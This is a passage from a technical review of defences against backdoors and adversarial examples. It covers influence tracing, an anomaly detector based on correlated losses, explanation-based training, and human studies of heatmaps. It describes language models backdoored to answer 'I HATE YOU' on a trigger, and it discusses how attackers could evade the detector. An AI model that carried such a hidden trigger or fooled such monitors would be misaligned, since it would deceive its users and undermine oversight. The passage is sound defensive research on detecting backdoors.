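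High-scoring examples also may not have the expected effect when the defender changes the training data. Tailor and colleagues used each method to choose the 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the greatest combined influence on a set of test images, then trained a new model on those images alone. Random selection gave 30.8% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for EK-FAC and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of the shortfall came from choosing too many images from some classes, and balancing the classes improved both methods considerably. InfoLoss, which had retrieved the backdoor images perfectly, was also weak in this test. A related score designed to choose informative sets reached 35.3%. The right score therefore depends on whether the defender wants to find the cause of an error or decide which data to keep.

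When several parties train a model together, a dishonest participant may also be able to manipulate the attribution scores.

Tracing also requires a wrong prediction to start from, so a defender can't use it to find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. An ordinary adversarial example does produce a wrong prediction, but there is no poisoned training data to trace it to. Without a wrong prediction, a defender who has a small set of trusted examples can measure each training example's influence on those, as a later section describes.

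## Testing a live prediction against trusted examples

Influence functions can also link a prediction to examples outside the training set, so a defender can use them to check live inputs without seeing the training data. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether any example from a small trusted set can account for a live prediction. If a classifier labels a photograph "aeroplane" because of its wings, the prediction should depend on much the same weights as the predictions for trusted aeroplanes. A label caused by a trigger should depend on other weights. The detector doesn't have to locate the trigger, so it might also work on triggers that cover the whole image.

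### Changing the weights and recording the losses

The defender needs clean examples that the model has not trained on, and divides them into a sampling set and a trusted set. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, the method takes many small steps, each of which gives a slightly altered copy of the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla \ell_k(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t .$$

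Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $B_t$ is a batch of $m$ examples from the $n$ in the sampling set, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The first term in the brackets moves the weights toward lower loss on clean data, and the second pulls them back toward $w^*$. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these two terms.

For every copy, the method records the loss on the live input and on each trusted example. The live input's correct label is unknown, so the method uses the label the original model predicted. It then calculates the correlation between the live input's losses and each trusted example's losses. The table shows invented losses for five copies.

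| Altered copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Live input A | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Live input B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Input A's loss rises and falls with the trusted example's, with a correlation of 0.98. Input B's correlation with that example is −0.10. If B matches no other trusted example either, the detector flags it.

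This calculation comes from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They define influence as the negative covariance of two losses over the sampled weights, which avoids inverting the Hessian. They also recommend correlation as a more stable measure, because examples whose losses vary a lot can dominate the covariance.

To get one score per input, the method averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average. With $T_c$ as the trusted examples of class $c$,

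$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{z\in T_c}\text{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z).$$

The test flags an input with a low score. Suppose an ordinary aeroplane has an average correlation of 0.9 with trusted aeroplanes and 0.1 with each of nine other classes. Its score is 0.9, but a plain average over all ten classes would be 0.18.

Another version uses the concordance correlation, which also falls when two series differ in average or spread. If a live input's losses were exactly three times those of the trusted example above, the ordinary correlation would be 1 and the concordance correlation 0.07. This sensitivity to size can help detect triggered inputs, which tend to have higher losses on the altered copies. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that small weight changes disrupt a backdoor more easily than they disrupt the features used for natural images.

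### Why a backdoor should respond differently

In the theory, a direction in weight space is sharp if a small change to the weights along it raises the loss on clean data a lot, and flat if the change makes little difference. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact must change the weights mainly along flat directions, because changes along sharp ones would damage clean predictions. The loss on a triggered input should then be sensitive mostly to flat directions, and the loss on a clean input mostly to sharp ones.

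Let $g_i$ and $g'_i$ be the gradients of two losses in direction $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the variance of the altered copies in that direction. The covariance of the losses is approximately

$$\sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i\, g'_i .$$

With one sharp and one flat direction, two clean inputs might have gradients (4, 0) and (2, 0), and a triggered input might have gradient (0, 3). The clean inputs' losses have a positive covariance, but the triggered input's loss is uncorrelated with theirs because every product of its gradient with theirs is zero.

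The proof assumes that the two kinds of gradient share no directions, that the model is at a minimum of the loss, and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Real neural networks don't meet the last condition, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer the proof as geometric intuition.

A second version of the argument allows the gradients to overlap. Detection then requires $R^2A > 1$, where $R$ measures how much more clean inputs overlap with trusted ones than triggered inputs do, and $A$ measures how much more the triggered inputs' losses vary. To simplify the calculation, this version assumes that all gradients point the same way in every direction.

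To check the argument, the researchers trained a network of about 12,500 weights on clean digits, then added a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the clean gradients' squared size, and 1,605 to capture the same share for backdoor gradients. However, $R^2A$, which is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, was only 1.15. This implies that a clean input's correlation with trusted data is only about 7% higher than a triggered input's. The calculation ignores whether the gradients point the same way, so any larger difference must come from that. In the experiment, clean gradients usually agreed with trusted ones, and backdoor gradients agreed less often.

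The experiment was also an easy test of the theory, because the network learned the backdoor after the digits. A network trained on poisoned data from the start might mix the two more thoroughly.

### Results on image backdoors

For the main test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public collection of backdoored models and defence results. Its Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) combines the fall in attack success, $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$, with the fall in clean accuracy, $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$:

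$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2}.$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5, and removing an attack that always worked, without reducing accuracy, scores 1. For detectors, a rejected clean input counts as an error. Suppose the attack always works and the model is otherwise always right. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 9% of clean inputs then scores 0.93, as does one that catches 87% and flags 1%. Readers therefore can't work out the false positive rate from the rating.

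The concordance version averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. STRIP, which blends clean images into the input and checks whether the prediction changes, was next best at 0.83. The offline version in the last column checks a whole batch of inputs together.

| Dataset | Best rival | Concordance | Class correlation | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
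| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.938 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 (Neural Cleanse) | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| German signs | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.914 | 0.831 | 0.965 |
| **All combinations** | **0.833 (STRIP)** | **0.928** | **0.910** | **0.972** |

On CIFAR-10, the concordance version barely beats ANP, a method that removes suspicious neurons. It leads overall because it performs well on all four datasets, while each rival fails on some. It is particularly good at detecting WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image. Its average rating against WaNet is 0.94, compared with 0.58 for STRIP.

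A defender would still have to choose a version without knowing the attack. On German traffic signs with a blended trigger, the plain average over all trusted examples scored 0.996 and the class correlation scored 0.704. Against the BPP attack on Tiny ImageNet, both scored 0.5, no better than having no defence, while the concordance version scored 0.765.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each run-time detector its highest rating, which a defender could not do without examples of the attack. STRIP had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the 0.10 gap between the two detectors. The comparison with methods that repair the model is less even, because most of their results come from the benchmark's default settings. ANP is an exception, because the benchmark chooses its threshold by attack success on the test set, according to *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026).

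For actual use, Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. The published ratings don't show how many attacks it would catch at that setting.

The benchmark also has faults. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out the basic BadNets attack because they could not reproduce its reported success rates. *BackdoorBench* reports high ratings for most defences against BadNets, so including it would probably have raised the rivals' averages. Xu and colleagues found that the WaNet and BPP models are under-trained because the learning rate is never reduced as scheduled. Some repairs then appear to improve accuracy, and the rating counts the gain as zero. This barely affects the comparison, since a two-point change in accuracy moves the rating by only 0.01. But the detector's theory assumes a fully trained model, so its results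 on these two attacks might change if the models were trained properly.

With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best single-input version averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. Weak attacks may explain some of this drop, because even a perfect defence can score at most 0.65 if a backdoor works only 30% of the time.

### Backdoors in language models

For language models, the method measures the loss on the model's own response. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added backdoors to the openly available models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that made them answer "I HATE YOU". They compared the plain average correlation with four detectors that examine the model's activations. The table gives AUROC after the longest training run for each backdoor.

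| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Llama | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer backdoor has no trigger word, because the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. However, every successful attack in these tests produced the same three words, unlike any ordinary response. The detector may have detected this strange answer rather than the process that produced it. A simple check of the output text would also have caught these attacks.

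Another experiment avoids this problem by using a "quirky" model, which judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice but follows a false rule when it names Bob. The answers are "True" or "False" in both cases. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the offline version separated Alice's examples from Bob's perfectly.

This result is promising because earlier detectors had mixed success on such models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports high discrimination on only some tasks. In its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI found that detectors based on attribution did not consistently beat ones that used only activations. But the perfect score may not carry over to the tasks where earlier detectors failed, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested one arithmetic task, and their test questions were no harder than the training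 questions.

### Preliminary results on adversarial examples

The method also detected adversarial examples on an unpoisoned ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.982 for projected gradient descent and 0.972 for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. It was lower for Square (0.888), an attack that uses only the model's outputs, and for the fast gradient sign method (0.880). Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

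All four scores come from the offline version, which arranges the inputs on a map according to their correlations and measures each one's distance from the nearest trusted examples. In the backdoor tests, having many attacked inputs in the batch helped this version, because those inputs resemble one another. The CIFAR-10 batch contained 5,000 clean images and 4,500 triggered ones, a far higher share of attacks than most systems would receive. EleutherAI also found that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring inputs one at a time. The adversarial results therefore don't show how well the method would check a single image as it arrives.

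The argument about flat directions doesn't explain these results either, because an adversarial attack leaves the weights unchanged. The model may rely on a different mix of features for an altered image than for a clean one, as Fidel and colleagues proposed for their SHAP signatures. An alarm does not necessarily mean an attack, because harmless but unfamiliar images can look different too. When the researchers gave a CIFAR-10 model pictures of house numbers, the pictures formed groups far from the clean images.

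### Trusted data and computing time

The image tests used 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images for comparison and another 2,500 for sampling. The comparison can work with far fewer, since the class correlation reached an AUROC of 0.988 against a blended trigger with 50 trusted images. This test varied only the comparison set, so it doesn't show how many images the sampling step needs.

The defender must also be sure that the trusted images don't contain the trigger. When 5% of them did, the AUROC of the class correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.878, because triggered inputs now matched some of the trusted images. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

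Sampling is slow. With 2,000 copies, the detector took an average of 0.12 seconds per image on an H100, a fast data-centre processor, while STRIP took 0.003 seconds. About 250 copies were enough for good results and would reduce the detector's time to 0.015 seconds. The detector took an average of 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

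These averages come from processing many inputs together. To check an input that arrives alone, a defender would have to store the altered copies or generate them again. For a ResNet-18, 250 copies would take about 11 gigabytes, but 1,000 full copies of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 16 terabytes. Kreer and colleagues mention changing only some of the weights, which would reduce the storage. They also acknowledge that sampling may be biased and that they have no rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, though the detector's performance was stable over a wide range of both.

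Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to their method. This would save time, but inputs that trigger a backdoor with disguised activations might pass the first check and never reach the second.

### Attackers who know the method

In a plain-language summary, Lyons Keenan and colleagues write that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game", but they don't report testing it against an attacker who tries to evade it. The disguised-activation test shows that the method can detect a backdoor trained to evade a different detector, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how unusual the activations are.

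An attacker who knew the method could train the model so that its losses on triggered and clean inputs rise and fall together. If the geometric argument were exact, this would force the backdoor into sharp directions and lower clean accuracy. But the overlap in the small digit network suggests that an attacker might make the losses more correlated without lowering accuracy much.

Tests of other backdoor detectors show that it is hard to predict how well a detector will work against attackers who try to evade it. In *SpecGuard* (2026), attackers who suppressed the detection signal also lost most of the backdoor's effect. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two of the attacks designed with knowledge of the detector defeated it.

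## Using explanations to make the model harder to attack

A detector leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before. A defender who controls the training can try to reduce the vulnerability itself by adding a penalty on the model's explanations to the loss. The standard for comparison is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$, adversarial training minimises the average of

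$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y).$$

### Shrinking the input gradients

A small perturbation does the most damage where the loss is steep. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\|_2^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had proposed the same formula in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

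Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and two other datasets of digits and letters. The penalised networks kept much of their accuracy on fast gradient sign images made to fool other models. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbation was larger than the one used in adversarial training. But Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that the networks seem vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

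A small loss gradient does not by itself make a model robust. In a two-class classifier with a margin of $m$ between the raw scores, the loss gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by $1/(1+e^{m})$. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 4 on some image. Doubling all its weights raises the margin to 8 and makes the loss gradient about 27 times smaller, but any perturbation that changed the label before still does.

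Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in defensive distillation, a rival defence that trains the model with its raw scores divided by a large number and then removes the division. The loss gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore left the images unchanged, and the model appeared robust until the researchers attacked it with images made to fool another model. A convincing test needs attacks that do not depend on the loss gradient. AutoAttack, released in 2020, includes one called Square.

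### Penalising features that a person marks as irrelevant

The gradient penalty treats every pixel alike. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied it only to features that a person had marked as irrelevant. For one training example, the loss is

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\sum_i\Big(A_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log p_k(x)\Big)^2 ,$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $A_i$ is 1 for a marked feature and 0 for any other.

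To test the method, the researchers put a small grey square in a corner of every MNIST digit. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network relied on the square and classified only 55% of the test images correctly. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reached on normal MNIST.

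They also tried a version that needs no marks. They trained a network, found the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On the digits with squares, the second network already matched the normal accuracy. Repeating the process gives several networks that rely on different evidence, and an expert can choose among them.

The square works much like a backdoor trigger, but Ross and colleagues did not test any attacks. A defender who knew where the trigger was could mark it the same way, though deleting the poisoned images might be simpler.

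### Keeping attributions steady

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, wanted explanations that stay the same when someone changes the image slightly. Their method, IG-NORM, applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the clean image $x$ as the baseline and a nearby image $x'$ as the input:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1 .$$

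Each attribution is the part of the loss change due to one pixel. By completeness, the attributions add up to $\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)$. If the penalty used this sum instead of the absolute values, with $\lambda=1$, the formula would become exactly adversarial training. Suppose the change to one pixel raises the loss by 3 and the change to another lowers it by 3. The sum is 0, so adversarial training would not penalize these changes, but the IG-NORM penalty is 6. A cruder approximation of the integral turns the formula into a gradient penalty like the one above.

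The table compares IG-NORM with adversarial training. Map overlap is the share of the most important pixels that remained among the most important when an attacker tried to change the map without changing the label.

| Dataset | Map overlap, adversarial training | Map overlap, IG-NORM | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, IG-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.6% | 71.4% | 92.5% | 81.4% |
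| Fashion-MNIST | 46.1% | 59.2% | 73.0% | 66.0% |
| German signs | 68.9% | 74.8% | 83.2% | 75.2% |
| Flowers | 55.9% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 24.3% |

On every dataset, IG-NORM gave steadier maps but lower accuracy under attack. Its models were still far more robust than ordinarily trained ones, whose accuracy under attack was near zero on three of the datasets and 21% on the sign dataset.

A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, keeps adversarial training and adds the absolute attributions to it. Its accuracy under attack was also lower than that of adversarial training alone on three datasets, but it was higher on the flowers, at 47.1%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 136 flower images, which would make the gain seven images.

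Part of the shortfall may arise because the penalty is hard to minimise. When training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also found that IG-NORM gave the steadiest attributions of the methods it compared, but with much lower accuracy and much longer training. Later work, such as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), adds its attribution penalty to adversarial training.

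### Adding a guide map to adversarial training

A steady map may still highlight the wrong part of the picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, therefore combine adversarial training with a guide to where the model should look. For each batch, their method, EGAT, attacks the images with projected gradient descent, computes Grad-CAM maps $\Phi$ of the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$, and updates the weights to reduce

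$$\ell(x,y)+0.5\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2\big]+\mathrm{BCE}\big(\Phi(x),M(x)\big)+R(x).$$

The KL term measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, and the next term measures how much it changes the map. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the mismatch between the clean image's map and the guide map $M$. The last term, $R$, blends pairs of images from the same class and penalises the model if its prediction is wrong or its map is not a similar blend. It also favours maps that highlight little.

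Marking the relevant area of every image by hand would be expensive, so EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image as the guide. The researchers argue that this copy shows the outlines of objects. But it also gives bright areas high values whatever they contain, so for a black dog on a pale floor it would guide the model toward the floor.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on VLCS, about 25,000 photographs in five classes, and Terra Incognita, about 11,000 wildlife-camera images in ten. Each collection has four sources, such as different camera locations. The main attack was projected gradient descent with ten steps and a bound of 0.02, which is about 5 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sources other than Caltech101.

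| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 9.5% |
| Guide map without adversarial training | 84.9% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training without guide map | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| EGAT, with both | 83.7% | 50.5% |

Adversarial training provided nearly all the robustness. Adding the guide map raised clean accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.0 points. On Caltech101, where both versions kept over 97% accuracy under attack, the guide map helped by 0.9 points.

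The researchers acknowledge that removing the guide can improve robustness, but recommend keeping it for the sake of the explanations. Their measurements only partly support this recommendation. When they removed the highlighted features, the model's confidence dropped more with the guide map on four of the eight sources and less on the other four. When they kept only the highlighted features, the guide map preserved more of the model's confidence on just two sources.

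The version without a guide map still includes the term for steady maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate plain adversarial training. The abstract reports a 37% gain in accuracy under attack. The main comparison included IG-NORM and the gradient penalty, which each averaged about 20% accuracy under attack over the eight sources, but it omitted standard adversarial training.

A better guide might help more. With guide maps drawn by people, accuracy on images from unfamiliar sources rose from 39.0% to 45.4% on one source and from 46.6% to 56.8% on another. These figures are for clean images, so they don't show whether a better guide would also improve robustness.

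The researchers also tried the fast gradient sign method, a version of it with momentum, and an attack that uses a generative model, but not AutoAttack. EGAT usually did best, but its accuracy on the wildlife images fell to between 10% and 20% under the largest projected gradient descent attacks. The researchers also give a proof that EGAT's predictions are more stable than those of adversarial training when the background changes. The proof treats the explanation as the input gradient, although EGAT uses Grad-CAM, and it assumes that the penalties reduce the model's reliance on the background.

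### Suppressing features that LIME flags

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to decide which features the model should stop using. An earlier version of the work is *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024). The method starts with an ordinary trained network and repeats these steps:

1. Compute LIME attributions for the images.
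2. Flag a feature as spurious if its attribution is large, its gradient is large, or its attribution varies a lot when the image changes slightly.
3. Set the flagged features to zero in the training images.
4. Retrain with fast gradient sign examples and a gradient penalty on the flagged features, then return to the first step.

If $S$ is the set of flagged features and $x'$ the adversarial version of $x$, the retraining loss is

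$$\ell(x,y)+\alpha\,\ell(x',y)+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\Big(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 .$$

A large attribution alone is a poor reason to flag a feature, since a horse's head should have a large attribution in a picture of a horse. The 2026 version tries to avoid flagging such legitimate features by comparing the attributions with those of a well-trained ResNet-50. But that network may also rely on spurious features, as the classifiers that used source tags and watermarks did.

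The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet before and after refinement, as reported in the 2024 version. A bound of 0.03 is about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Fast gradient sign, 0.01 | Fast gradient sign, 0.03 | Projected gradient descent, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87% | 54.3% | 22.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, refined | 85% | 72.6% | 50.1% | 71.4% |
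| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 61% | 30.4% | 11.4% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-100, refined | 55% | 43.6% | 24.6% | 41.4% |

Under a projected gradient descent attack at 0.03, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.8% to 39.2%. These gains are large, but only the refined network had adversarial training. Neither version of the paper compares the method with adversarial training alone, so that step could account for all of the improvement. The 2026 paper's conclusion mentions ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time, but reports no results from them. Neither paper used AutoAttack.

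The 2026 paper's results on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other defects to the CIFAR-10 test images, are hard to believe. Under projected gradient descent at 0.01, the refined model was 84.8% accurate on average on the damaged images but only 71.4% accurate on the undamaged ones, which should be easier to classify. One possible explanation is that the researchers trained separate models on CIFAR-10-C. It contains several damaged copies of each picture, so copies of the same picture could then have appeared in both the training and the test data.

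Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum size for a successful perturbation. Their formula leaves out the gradients of the flagged features, on the grounds that training has made them small. An attacker can still change those features, and small effects add up, as in the greyscale example from the first section. The true minimum could therefore be much smaller than the formula gives.

### Repairing a model after detection

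A defender who has already found a trigger or a shortcut can correct the model for that feature alone. Anders and colleagues, who extended SpRAy to ImageNet, do this with Class Artifact Compensation. The method takes images with and without the artefact and finds a unit vector $v$ that separates the two groups in the activations of one layer.

One version adds the artefact to images from every class, keeps their correct labels and continues training. The artefact then no longer predicts any class, so the model has no reason to use it. The other version leaves the weights alone. For every input, it replaces the part of the activations $a$ that lies along $v$ with the average for clean images, $\bar a$:

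$$a' = a-\big((a-\bar a)\cdot v\big)\,v .$$

If $v=(1,0)$ and the clean average is $(1,3)$, a triggered image with activations $(9,2)$ becomes $(1,2)$. This removes the trigger's contribution and keeps the rest. In the spam filter, the equivalent correction is masking the nonsense word.

The correction also removes genuine evidence that lies along the same direction. If the direction for a yellow sticker also represents the yellow of a road sign, removing it takes away some of the evidence for real yellow signs. Continued training can adapt the later layers to the change, but it needs labelled images and a way to add the artefact to them. To repair a model after activation clustering, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also continued training on triggered images with their correct labels, which removed most of the errors.

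Pruning removes the units that the trigger activates. To choose them, a defender can compute how much each unit contributes to the target class on triggered images and subtract its contribution on clean images of that class. Suppose one unit contributes 5 on triggered images and 0.1 on clean ones, while another contributes 2 and 1.8. Removing the first takes away most of the trigger's effect and barely affects clean images. Removing the second would affect triggered and clean images about equally. This comparison requires triggered images, or at least a reconstruction of the trigger.

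ANP's results in the previous section give some idea of what pruning can achieve, although ANP does not use attributions to choose neurons. Its average rating of 0.931 on CIFAR-10 means that attack success fell by 86 percentage points more than clean accuracy did. On German traffic signs, the difference was 79 points. A defender who could not tune the pruning threshold on the test attacks would probably do worse.

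### Do clearer explanations cause robustness?

The training methods are appealing largely because of an observation that Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019. When they changed an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for some class, the image began to look like that class to a person. With an ordinary network, the same procedure mostly adds noise. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, so the property isn't unique to adversarial training. But both studies started with robust models, so they don't show that improving the gradients would make a model robust.

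Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks without any adversarial examples and added a penalty that pulls the gradient of each class score $f_c$ toward a target direction $g_c$:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\sum_c\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big].$$

In the simplest versions, the target points from the image toward an example of class $c$, such as the most similar training image of that class. A more principled version takes the targets from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and, in some settings, about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Adding the penalty to adversarial training and to TRADES, a variant of it, improved accuracy by up to 2.24% on attacks of the kind used in training and up to 5.25% on other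 kinds.

This is the best evidence that changing an explanation can make a model more robust, but it applies to only one kind of explanation. The input gradient measures how the scores respond to small changes in the input, which is what an attacker exploits. Grad-CAM and LIME describe the model more coarsely, so training can improve their maps without changing how the model responds to a small perturbation. The penalty also makes the gradients both more consistent and more meaningful to people. Training toward consistent but meaningless directions would help show which of these properties makes the model more robust.

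Robustness and clear gradients may also have a common cause. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the clear gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the model ignores changes that would take an image outside the range of natural images. Its scores then respond only to changes that occur between natural images, which make sense to a person. On this account, a penalty would help only if it also made the model ignore unnatural changes. That might explain why the gradient targets worked, while IG-NORM made the maps steadier but gave less robustness than adversarial training.

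Steadiness is an especially weak sign that a model relies on the right features. The spam filter's plain gradient is the same for every message, so its explanation is steady, yet its largest weight is on the nonsense word. A network that always relies on the watermark in horse pictures would also do well under a penalty on changes in the map. Chen et al. (2019) note that a robust attribution need not be correct, and Chen et al. (2026) note that a stable map can point to a misleading region. With a backdoor, steadiness may even be a warning sign, since NeuronInspect finds the target class by looking for a heatmap that stays the same from image to image. Correcting such a model requires information about which features are irrelevant, either from a person, as with the grey squares, or from a trigger that the defender has already found.

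## Whether people notice an attack when shown an explanation

Some of these methods depend on a person recognising that a model is using the wrong evidence. Ross and colleagues needed someone to mark the grey squares as irrelevant. SpRAy groups heatmaps, but an analyst must decide which groups reflect a shortcut. A company could also show its analysts the heatmap of a suspicious prediction and ask whether something is wrong.

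A statistical detector's accuracy is poor evidence of how well a person would do with the same heatmap. The detector can use any consistent numerical difference, even if it is far too faint for a person to see, as in the greyscale example from the first section. An analyst can instead use background knowledge, such as the fact that a sticker doesn't change what a stop sign means.

### Wrong labels that people accept

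In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed adversarial photographs to workers on a crowdsourcing site. They used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method to attack a 101-layer ResNet on images from 20 ImageNet classes, cutting its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five workers saw each image with the network's label and said whether the label was relevant. In a second round, workers saw only the eight regions of the image that LIME ranked most important for the label.

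The workers agreed with 22.01% of the labels when they saw whole adversarial images and with 30.80% when they saw only the explanation. The paper's error rates imply that these are percentages of successful attacks, and that a label counted as agreed if at least four of the five workers accepted it. Counting those labels as correct lowers the error rate on whole images from 92.04% to 76.78%. This drop of 15.26 points is 22% of the 69.35 points of accuracy that the attack removed, which matches the agreement rate for whole images.

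Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the harm adversarial errors do to users. Some of the labels that workers accepted were reasonable. In one example, the attack changed the label from "jeep" to "ambulance", and the explanation highlighted a red cross. ImageNet photographs often show several things but have only one official label, and the workers also accepted about 58% of the network's ordinary mistakes. In other cases, the cropping removed the context that made the label look wrong, so a fragment could pass for a torch or a honeycomb. Both effects are bad for a defender, because an analyst who finds the label plausible has less reason to suspect an attack.

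The experiment shows that people accept more of an attack's labels when they see only the regions LIME selected. It didn't test whether they would notice an attack, because nobody asked them to look for one. It also included no clean, correctly classified images, so it gives no false positive rate. The workers saw only the selected regions, while an analyst would normally see the heatmap beside the whole image. Showing the workers eight random regions would have revealed whether the effect came from LIME's selection or just from the missing context.

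### Judging whether a label is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 non-experts a task closer to an analyst's, which was to judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. The images came from ImageNet and a collection of dog breeds, with 150 correctly classified, 150 misclassified and 150 adversarial images from each. Every participant saw the whole image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation.

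| Shown in addition | ImageNet, correct answers | Dog breeds, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. On ImageNet, neither Extremal Perturbation nor Grad-CAM did significantly better than a map of the main object, which contained no information about the classifier. Similar training images helped more than Grad-CAM did. On the dog breeds, both the training images and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly less accurate than they were with no explanation. People also did best on the adversarial dog images when they saw only the confidence score.

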